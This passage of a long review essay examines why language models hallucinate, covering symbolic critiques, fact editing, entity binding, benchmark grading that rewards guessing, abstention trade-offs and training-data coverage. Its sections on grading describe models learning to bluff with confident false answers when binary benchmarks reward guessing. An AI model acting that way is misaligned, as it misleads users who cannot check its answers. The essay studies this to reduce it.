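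Marcus proposed that the mind keeps a separate store for each fact and gives each individual a permanent code, like a social security number. The code can't be the person's name, because if a friend changes his name from Samuel to Mark, we still know what we knew about him. In such a system, inference is separate from recall. To conclude that penguins have gizzards, the system must apply a rule to two stored facts, that penguins are birds and that birds have gizzards. A network that stores everything in shared connections produces known and inferred facts by the same process. Of the book's arguments, this one bears most directly on hallucination, because such a network produces a guess about Shearer's nationality in the same way as a memory of it.

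The book also discusses an obvious reply. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly mixed new facts with old ones while training the penguin network, and it learned both the penguin and the other animals accurately. Marcus objected that each repetition of the new fact required rehearsing all 56 old ones, which is implausible for people. But this objection concerns human memory, and pretraining does mix facts together on an enormous scale. Aunt Esther's lottery win therefore probably exaggerates how far attributes drift in a language model. The example is closer to what happens when someone changes a single fact in a model that has finished training.

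Marcus still holds the general position. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that AI needs more than scaling and recommend systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Their case is broader than the one about Shearer's biography because they stress reliable reasoning as well as structured knowledge.

### What explicit knowledge would offer

Others in the symbolic tradition attribute hallucination to using language models for the wrong job. Hammond and Leake (2023), in *Large Language Models Need Symbolic AI*, call them engines for fluency. They argue that a model can present an assertion only as likely, and may give a different one next time. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave different answers for Kalai's birthday. Hammond and Leake want symbolic programs to find the facts, have the model put them into words, and then check the result.

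They go too far in claiming that the statistical nature of these models makes them incapable of remembering facts, since the best models in the WikiProfile study appear to have encoded nearly all of the facts tested. Their complaint that a model can't trace a statement to its source holds up better, because training doesn't record in the parameters which document a fact came from.

Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat led for four decades, shows what the alternative would look like. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe how its staff spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of assertions in formal logic. Most are rules of thumb about everyday life. Suppose a user tells Cyc that someone sees their daughter take her first step, then asks whether that person is smiling. Cyc can combine rules such as these:

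- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, it makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction, so it answers yes. If the user asks why, it can list every step and the source of every rule. It also attaches each assertion to a context, so it can store two kings of Sweden for different periods without contradiction. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy system to distinguish claims it has failed to establish from claims it has concluded are false, and to accurately represent what information it lacks.

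Most of these rules have exceptions, so Cyc's conclusion is strongly supported but not proven. Lenat and Marcus mention arguments of a hundred steps. If each step were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

Cyc would also be less help with Shearer than its size suggests, because it looks up most plain facts on the internet or in databases, much as a person would, and so would depend on an outside source for his nationality. It could still notice conflicts, such as a biography that gives him two birthplaces. Lenat and Marcus propose a hybrid in which each kind of system checks the other. For example, a user might distrust a language model's claim that no logical argument supports, or a logical conclusion unlike anything in human writing. Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside the company that owns it, according to *Building Trustworthy AI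 by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), so it serves here mainly as an ideal.

### No place for a proposition

In June 2025 the psychologist Steven Pinker told Richard Dawkins that neural networks hallucinate because nothing in them corresponds to a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A proposition is what a sentence asserts, and it can be true or false. *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a philosophy paper, develops this remark into an argument. It says that language models represent meaning at the level of tokens, but truth is a property of propositions. To state only truths, a system must be able to represent truth, and for that it must represent propositions. Removing false sentences from the training text wouldn't help, because a model trained only on true sentences could still combine their words into false ones.

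The paper defines a proposition by its role in a system. A proposition is a separate unit that is true or false (or has some probability of being true). An engineer can find it and change it without disturbing other units, and it is linked to a state of affairs that someone could check. The record "p3, birthday, 2 February" comes close to this definition, but a language model has no comparable record.

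The argument fails as a claim about what is strictly necessary, because a program that always abstains never states a falsehood, yet represents no propositions. The claim is more plausible for a system that must also answer a wide range of questions. Even so, the paper accepts that networks represent simple propositions, in a form spread across many vectors, and cites studies that found directions in a network's activations related to truth. So models lack independence between propositions, which is close to Marcus's complaint about shared connections. Experiments are needed to determine how much harm this sharing does.

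The philosopher David Chalmers is more optimistic about finding propositions inside models. He points out that people also give many wrong answers, and that models are consistently right on many subjects, which suggests that they have true beliefs. *Language Without Propositions* replies that people make mistakes against a background of beliefs they can justify. It appeals to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that we can interpret a speaker only if most of what they believe is true by our own standards, and claims that language models produce too many falsehoods to meet this condition. This seems wrong about current models, at least on well-documented subjects. A system that can reproduce nearly all the facts in a sample of Wikipedia has the background of agreement that Davidson required.

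As a remedy, *Language Without Propositions* proposes giving each basic proposition its own direction in the model's vector space, at right angles to all the others. But a space of 10,000 dimensions has only 10,000 directions at right angles to one another, far fewer than the number of facts a large model stores. The paper presents the idea as a research programme and calls it a deliberate idealisation. Any practical version would have to let the directions overlap, which brings interference back, or use far more memory.

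### Whether a model's words refer to anything

A more radical criticism is that a model's words don't refer to people or things, because the network has only processed text. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby sees language models as realising Ferdinand de Saussure's view that signs get their meaning from their relations to other signs. On such a view, a model can place the name "Harry Shearer" near "Simpsons" and "actor", but nothing connects the name to the man.

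Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen disagree in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke's example is the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The only thing many people believe about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact found first. When they say "Peano", they still refer to Peano rather than Dedekind, because they picked up the name through a chain of use that goes back to him. The strings in a model's training text have similar histories. People wrote "Harry Shearer" to talk about Shearer, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the name to refer to him when a model produces it.

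The main doubt is whether a model continues the chain or only copies its traces. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same person as before, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. *Language Without Propositions* summarises a different proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. Training a model to give accurate answers selects internal states for how well the resulting words match the world, and this may give those states a function that involves the world. The paper replies that causal links to the world are vague and easily broken, and that further training introduces new errors.

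Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, reference doesn't guarantee truth. "Harry Shearer is British" is a false claim about a man from Los Angeles only because the name refers to him. *Language Without Propositions* points out more generally that a model could ground every word correctly and still combine the words into a false proposition. The biography therefore contains two different kinds of error. The name "David Stanhill" appears to refer to nobody, as "Henrietta" does when it is supposed to name Marcus's chicken. The word "British" has a meaning, but the model applied it to the wrong person.

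A history of use also doesn't always settle who a name refers to. The toy knowledge base has two women named Ines Varga, and a chain of use could lead back to each of them, so the name alone doesn't determine which one a model's sentence is about. Even if that were settled, the sentence could still give the wrong birthday.

### Facts that researchers can locate and edit

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues came close to changing single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J without affecting others. This would be impossible if a network held only statistics about which words occur together. They first ran a prompt about the Space Needle, which the model completed with "Seattle". They then ran it again with noise added to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model failed, and copied individual vectors from the first run into the second to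 see which ones restored "Seattle". Vectors at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers, had a strong effect, and the MLPs in those layers seemed to be responsible.

To edit a fact, the researchers treated one weight matrix W in such an MLP as a kind of lookup table. Given a vector k for a subject (the key), the matrix returns a vector Wk that contributes facts about it (the value). To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an editor changes W so that the Tower's key, k\*, returns a new value, v\*. The smallest change that does this also shifts the value for any other key k, by

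(v\* − Wk\*) × (k · k\*) / (k\* · k\*)

If k is at right angles to k\*, the shift is zero. If the two keys have the same length and an overlap of 0.1, the other subject's value moves a tenth as much as the Tower's. Meng and colleagues used a weighted version of this rule that protects existing facts better, but overlap still matters. The same process gave Aunt Esther's relatives a lottery win. In a knowledge base, identifiers match exactly or not at all, so correcting p3's birthday can't affect p4's.

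Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Language Without Propositions* cites a case from Nicola De Cao and colleagues in which correcting a model's answer for the capital of Namibia made it less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia. The paper takes such side effects as evidence that models have no proper place for facts. It also describes the middle layers as a product of post-training, which can't be right in general, since Meng and colleagues found factual associations in those layers in models that had only been pretrained.

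These experiments weaken the claim that a language model learns only which words go together. A subject's key and value work somewhat like a record, and the model can still give an edited fact when the question is reworded. But the experiments also support the claim that facts about different individuals share the same parameters, which allows attributes to drift from one individual to another.

### Binding in the prompt and binding in memory

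Networks can keep individuals apart much better when the facts are in front of them. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), with prompts such as one that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. In sufficiently large models of the Pythia and LLaMA families, they found that the vector for each person or place was roughly a sum of two parts:

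- Alice: f(Alice) + b₁, and France: g(France) + c₁
- Bob: f(Bob) + b₂, and Thailand: g(Thailand) + c₂

The first part represents the person or place, and the second is a tag that marks which pair it belongs to. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped Alice's and Bob's tags, the model's answers changed as if they had swapped homes. The names and places had stayed the same, so the model was using the tags to match each person with a place.

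Such tags resemble what Marcus had in mind. *The Algebraic Mind* praises a 1998 model of infants' understanding of objects in which each object has a record with an arbitrary identifying number. The programmer built those records in, and Marcus argued that multilayer perceptrons could never learn to make such distinctions. Transformers evidently can learn something similar, which shows that a network can acquire a way of separating individuals without anyone programming records into it. This doesn't refute his argument about perceptrons, because transformers also have attention.

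The tags have limits even within a prompt. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that models rely partly on the order in which pairs appear, which becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. The models then rely more on other cues, such as the content of the paired word.

More importantly, the tags are part of the activations, which the network calculates afresh for each text, so they are not permanent identifiers like p1 and p2. These experiments do not show that training stores an equivalent of those identifiers in the parameters. A model that reads the department's records could use temporary tags to distinguish the two women named Ines Varga. When it answers from memory, the name gives it the same tokens for both women, and only the rest of the question can distinguish them. This fits the results of *Scientist QA*, in which most models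 made no errors when the prompt contained both scientists' profiles.

The evidence counts most against the first of the three steps in Marcus's argument. Models reliably recall many well-known facts without a separate record for each individual, so such records can't be necessary in every case, though they may still be necessary to guarantee correct recall. His claim that attributes drift between individuals holds up better for facts in the parameters than for facts in the prompt, but we can't infer from it how often the drift occurs. Missing records also can't be the only cause of hallucination, because the statistical bounds apply to any architecture that reproduces the distribution of its training text.

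## The argument that training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing after post-training because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. A model that lacks a fact can still avoid a false statement by not guessing. For example, DeepSeek-V3 could have replied "I don't know" when asked for Kalai's birthday, regardless of why it lacked the date.

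### Why a guess never costs points

In an exam, a student who is unsure of a date may write "30 September" instead of "sometime in autumn", because only a specific date can earn the mark. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right scores more than 0 on average.

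Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, Model A abstains, while Model B guesses and gets three right. Model B scores 73 and Model A scores 70, although Model B has made 27 false statements and Model A has made none.

This result describes the best strategy for a test-taker who understands the grading. A network doesn't learn by reading the grading rules, so the argument also needs a link between grading and training. Reinforcement learning can provide one if the reward is a binary grade. "I don't know" is then never rewarded and a guess sometimes is, so each correct guess makes guessing more likely. Selection can have the same effect, since a developer who releases the version that scores highest on binary-graded tests will tend to release one that guesses.

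Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading, marking answers right or wrong and giving no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which contain difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patches pass a set of tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each response on a scale from 1 to 10. Even under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response containing a hallucination. Language models also grade three of the nine binary benchmarks, and they sometimes mark a confident wrong answer as correct, which slightly strengthens the incentive to bluff.

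Researchers have built many tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more will help while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing useful, a model still scores better by guessing if answers are graded only as right or wrong.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its average score is

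c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The average score is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula). A guess that is 60% likely to be right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, compared with +0.6 under ordinary grading. An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores +0.2, so it is still worth giving. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and the same answer would score −1 on average.

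Penalties like this have a long history in human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. The SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to t = 0.2, which is just enough to bring the expected score of a blind guess down to zero.

Earlier hallucination researchers had also used penalties. Kalai and colleagues' main additions are stating the confidence target openly and building it into established benchmarks. Developers have to guess how cautious to make a model if the target is hidden, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. With a stated target, one model can do well at every setting by changing how often it abstains. In a talk on the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala called this "behavioral calibration", meaning that the model says "I don't know" whenever its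 confidence is below the target. An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing the error rates.

An instruction alone may not be enough, since DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday despite being told to answer only if it knew. The penalty for wrong answers has to be applied in training as well as stated in the prompt.

Penalizing failed attempts also may not suit every benchmark. Kalai and colleagues propose adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis argues in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that attempts that might fail can be useful when a model is writing code. A programmer can run a patch to see whether it works. The case for a penalty is stronger when someone asks for a stranger's birthday, because they usually have no such way to check the answer.

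### What post-training does to calibration

A model can meet a confidence target only if something in it tracks how likely its answer is to be right. Base models have such a signal, at least on multiple-choice questions. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 afterwards.

Abstention can't explain this change, because the only possible answers were A, B, C and D. The larger gap makes it harder to apply a target such as 75%, but the signal may still be usable. Suppose a model assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time, and 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time. Both figures are far too high, but a cut-off at 95% would still separate the better answers from the worse ones.

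Post-training doesn't make models less truthful overall. Kalai and colleagues cite several common methods that reduce hallucinations, especially the repetition of conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions. Vempala likewise said that post-training lowers both hallucination and calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that binary grading limits this improvement.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

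The example answers used in post-training can also encourage guessing, even without any grading. If an example gives a birthday that the parameters already hold, imitating it teaches the network to report what it has stored. If the parameters don't hold the date, the network can fit the example only by memorising it or by becoming more likely to give a date for any unfamiliar name. The second change would also affect its answers about other people.

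Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They checked which questions a model could already answer, then varied the share of new facts in its fine-tuning data. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the others, and as it learned them, it made more errors on questions it could previously answer. Kalai and colleagues summarise the pattern as a fall in hallucination followed by a rise, which suggests that stopping training early would avoid much of the harm.

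*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), by Katie Kang and colleagues, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers given for unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. A developer can therefore make the model more likely to abstain by labelling those examples "I don't know". The developer has to choose the labels separately for each model, because a large model may have learned facts that a small one has not.

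These experiments support the view that post-training influences whether a model makes a false statement when it does not know the answer. They also weaken the claim that grading is the main reason models guess, because models can also learn to guess by imitation. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave could have come from either kind of training, or from a tendency in the base model that neither removed.

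### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, as in Kalai and colleagues' scheme with the confidence threshold t set to 0.5. At launch, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

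The test's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines it as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra.

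The table below combines the current results with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October. Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy are calculated from their other scores. The last two columns show the same answers rescored with the penalties for t = 0.75 and t = 0.9. Rounding makes these scores approximate.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
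|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable ranks first and Argon last with no penalty, but at a penalty of 9 Argon ranks first and Fable third. At a penalty of 3, Fable and the two Gemini models are too close to separate. Which model looks best depends largely on the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues warned for tests that don't state a target. The models might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated a larger penalty, so the last two columns can't be used to predict how they would do on such a test.

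A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis lists the small model LFM3-1.7B among those with the lowest rates, at 8%. A model that always abstained would have a rate of zero on this measure.

Different tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same model, so a rate means little unless the questions and the denominator are also given. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and later the same day as 2%. On AA-Omniscience, the model's rate was about 50%.

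### What these rates say about the cause

The range from 4% to 59% shows that guessing is not a fixed property of large language models, and developers can change it quickly. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor. These results fit the argument from rewards better than an explanation based only on storage, since a model that lacks a fact can evidently learn to withhold an answer.

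But the companies compete on many of the same public benchmarks, and their models still differ widely in how often they guess. If Google's models abstain on most of what they don't know and OpenAI's guess on more than half, binary benchmarks alone can't explain the guessing, and each company's private training methods must matter as well. AA-Omniscience measures the resulting behaviour, so it can't show whether a change in rewards, example answers or something else produced it.

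Leaderboards have begun to give some credit for abstaining. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience 8% of the weight in its overall index of model intelligence, and gave avoiding hallucination 4%. More of the weight, 18%, still went to GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the binary benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey, where a guess could only help. A newer version of the index has since replaced this one and still includes AA-Omniscience among its nine tests.

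### What abstention costs

Abstaining also withholds answers that would have been right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 50 of them its answer is 96% likely to be right, on 30 it is 60% likely, and on 20 it is 10% likely. If the model answers everything, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong. If it answers only when it is more than 75% confident, it gets 48 right and 2 wrong, which avoids 30 false statements but gives up 20 correct answers. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer a model that answers everything, while someone asking about a drug dose should prefer the cautious one.

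There are signs that real models answer fewer questions correctly when they guess less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% and answered 50% of questions correctly, five percentage points fewer than Google's previous model of that class. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 51%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43, because Argon's lower accuracy offset its smaller number of wrong answers.

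GPT-6 Astra seems to be a counterexample. Its accuracy was four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though it guessed much less often. The figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 38% of all questions to about 19%. Artificial Analysis concludes that this improvement did not reduce accuracy, which slightly overstates the evidence. Astra may also store more facts than Sol, and this could mask correct answers lost to abstaining. A fair test would compare one model's answers with and without permission to abstain. Still, the figures make it unlikely that Astra abstained at random, because that would have removed right answers along with wrong ones.

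To abstain selectively, a model must recognise which of its answers are doubtful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activations and its replies to questions about its own confidence help to predict whether its answers are correct. These signals can mislead, though, as when a familiar name led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Karpathy with someone else's paper. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the model puts its confidence at 90% for the 30 answers that are only 60% likely to be right. It will then answer all 30 even if the instructions set a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, and will make 14 false statements instead of 2.

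A model that knew exactly how likely each of its answers was to be right would still make errors. If it answers only when it is more than 75% confident, it will still give answers that are 80% likely to be right, and one in five of those will be false. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but by Guo and Li's theorem, no threshold can reject every false claim when memory is scarce without also rejecting the facts.

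## How closely false answers follow gaps in the training data

If gaps in the training data cause false answers, a model should give more false answers about facts that its training text rarely or never mentions. To test this, researchers need to estimate how often each fact appears in that text. Leading AI companies don't publish their training data, so researchers have counted relevant documents in public collections, used substitutes such as Wikipedia page views, or trained smaller models on text in which they controlled how often each fact appeared.

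### Counting documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in several public pretraining collections. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when about 10,000 were.

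These counts were rough. When the researchers read one "relevant" document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. But counting documents that mentioned both names was better than counting those that mentioned one. Among questions whose two names rarely appeared together, the number of documents mentioning just one of them no longer predicted accuracy.

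Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered similar questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, so the rare questions were not badly worded. They may still have been harder to guess, which this test would not show because people could read the answers in the text.

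The researchers also tested this directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They deleted every relevant document for a sample of trivia questions, 100 from each frequency band, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. It did about as well as the first on questions that had lost few, because the first had mostly got those wrong too.

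The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model was trained on less text and was slightly worse in general. Testing both models on questions whose documents were untouched would have shown how much of the drop came from this general decline. Still, a slight decline can't easily explain why the drop was so much larger for well-documented facts, so the experiment is good evidence that documents about a fact cause correct answers. It doesn't show whether a chatbot trained without those documents would have abstained, because the prompts gave four solved examples and then called for an answer.

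Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, since Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from little-viewed Wikipedia pages. But the comparison is loose, because a page with few readers may describe facts that many documents repeat.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured the popularity of subjects by page views. Models were more accurate about popular subjects for almost every type of fact, and most of the improvement from larger models was also on those subjects. Page views seem to be a reasonable substitute for frequency in training text. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probabilities that 22 models gave to the names of people and things. The average rank correlation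 was 0.70, where 1 would mean that both measures put the names in the same order.

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it lacks the fact or despite having stored it, and these correlations don't distinguish the two cases. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) found errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer, even when the prompt contained no misinformation.

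### Citations from 38 models

*Predictable Confabulations* covers newer models and combines size and coverage in one formula. Its 38 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were each asked for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged in breadth from energy, with 8.6 million works in the scholarly index OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the 8,913 references the models produced.

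The researchers scored each reference for authenticity, according to how well its title, authors, year, venue and identifier matched a real publication. They multiplied this by a score for relevance to the topic. They then fitted a formula to the results from 16 models that use all their parameters for every token:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The paper defines P only as the parameter count, but the constants only make sense if P is in billions. With the full count, the formula would give even a model with a billion parameters a nearly perfect score on every topic.

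For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has 1.2 million works, the sum inside the brackets is 1.48 × 2.61 + 0.46 × 6.09 − 5.19, or about 1.47. The predicted quality is then 0.81. The same calculation gives the other values here:

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |
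| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |

A real paper with the wrong year or only partial relevance gets partial credit, so a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that 81% of the references exist. In this formula, multiplying the number of parameters by ten raises the score as much as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. The paper estimates that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the narrow topic, but its published constants give about 33 trillion, still about 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

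The formula's shape comes from superposition, in which a frequent fact has a stronger signal and a larger network has less interference. The formula implies three regimes, and the references in each look different. At the bottom of the curve, models mostly fill in a template, much like the Mad Libs that Marcus describes, with common surnames in the author blank. Qwen3 8B used only 62 surnames as first authors in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared on all 24 topics. Of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different publication years.

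In the middle of the curve, models often cite real papers but get details wrong, and quality rises steadily with model size and topic frequency. For example, 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's references were fully verified and 42% were unverified, compared with 72% and 13% for Llama 3.1 405B. Gains should level off at the top, where Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score of 0.85 suggests there is still room to improve.

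### What the citation formula leaves out

Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in quality and topic frequency for another 18%, which leaves 40% unexplained. Models of the same size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B 0.05. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 and 0.45. Differences in training must matter a good deal.

*Predictable Confabulations* acknowledges a more basic problem with its measure of topic frequency, which mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often the training text repeats each one. A model asked for papers on climate change can name any of 1.2 million works, while one asked about rural school dropout has 32 to choose from. Broad topics would therefore be easier even if a model had stored every paper equally well.

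Citation counts provide better evidence, because a much-cited paper's details appear in many bibliographies. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. One would expect this difference if small models retain only the most repeated references and larger ones also retain rarer ones.

Matthew Smith, the paper's first author, co-founded SourceVerify. His four co-authors compared its verdicts with human ratings and found 94.4% agreement. All the disagreements concerned real papers that the service failed to confirm, so it probably slightly overstated how often the models invented citations. The prompt also called for only a list, with no commentary, which left little room for a model to reply that it didn't know ten papers on a narrow topic. The results therefore show how often models invent citations when told to list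 them, which is probably more often than in ordinary use.

### Languages with less text

Coverage also differs between languages. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, drew 2,000 facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, and put them to two models from 2024 as ordinary questions. They grouped languages into tiers, with the least-resourced in Tier 3:

| Model | English | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
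|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% wrong | 35.7% wrong | 44.1% wrong |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% wrong | 39.2% wrong | 48.3% wrong |

Both models declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions. Newer models may do better, but the pattern and the difference between types of fact both fit the idea that less text leads to more false answers. Dates are harder to infer from other information, and in English, GPT-4o was wrong on 34.2% of questions about dates and other temporal facts, compared with 12.8% of questions about geographic facts.

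The language results have other possible explanations. A model may misinterpret a question in a language it handles poorly. It may also have learned the fact from English text but fail to recall it in another language, in which case the fact is not missing from the training data. Asking every question in every language, including English, would help separate these causes. Shen and colleagues sampled facts by language tier, so the tiers may also differ in how obscure their facts are.

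### Names for things that do not exist

Researchers can test a complete gap in the training data by asking about something that doesn't exist. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made 62,411 names for nonexistent things by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and tested 23 models on all or part of the set. They counted an answer as a hallucination unless the model abstained in some way.

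The results for invented technical terms depended heavily on the question:

| Model | Asked whether the term exists | Asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

The rate of false answers ranged from 3% to 87% even though coverage was the same in every row, so a gap in the training text doesn't determine what a model will do. The question also affects the answer, because asking what a term means assumes that it means something. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York. Training has an effect too, and greater size doesn't reliably help. Llama 3.3 70B explained more nonexistent terms than Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 3 32B explained more than the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion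 parameters, but fewer than the smallest version, which has 1.7 billion.

Jung and Gonen argue that nonexistent names can stand in for rare ones. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names. Rates for nonexistent names correlated at 0.777 with rates for rare real names (at most 15 appearances in the Dolma corpus), but at only 0.306 with rates for common names (at least 500 appearances). So a model that tends to answer questions about invented names also tends to answer questions about rare ones. But answers about rare names can be right because those names are real, so the correlation doesn't give an error rate for rare facts.

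The scoring is also harsh in some cases. A model that infers what "pericline circuit" might mean from its parts counts as hallucinating unless it also expresses doubt. The models that abstained most on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common names, so part of their good performance may come from general caution.

### Setting the singleton rate

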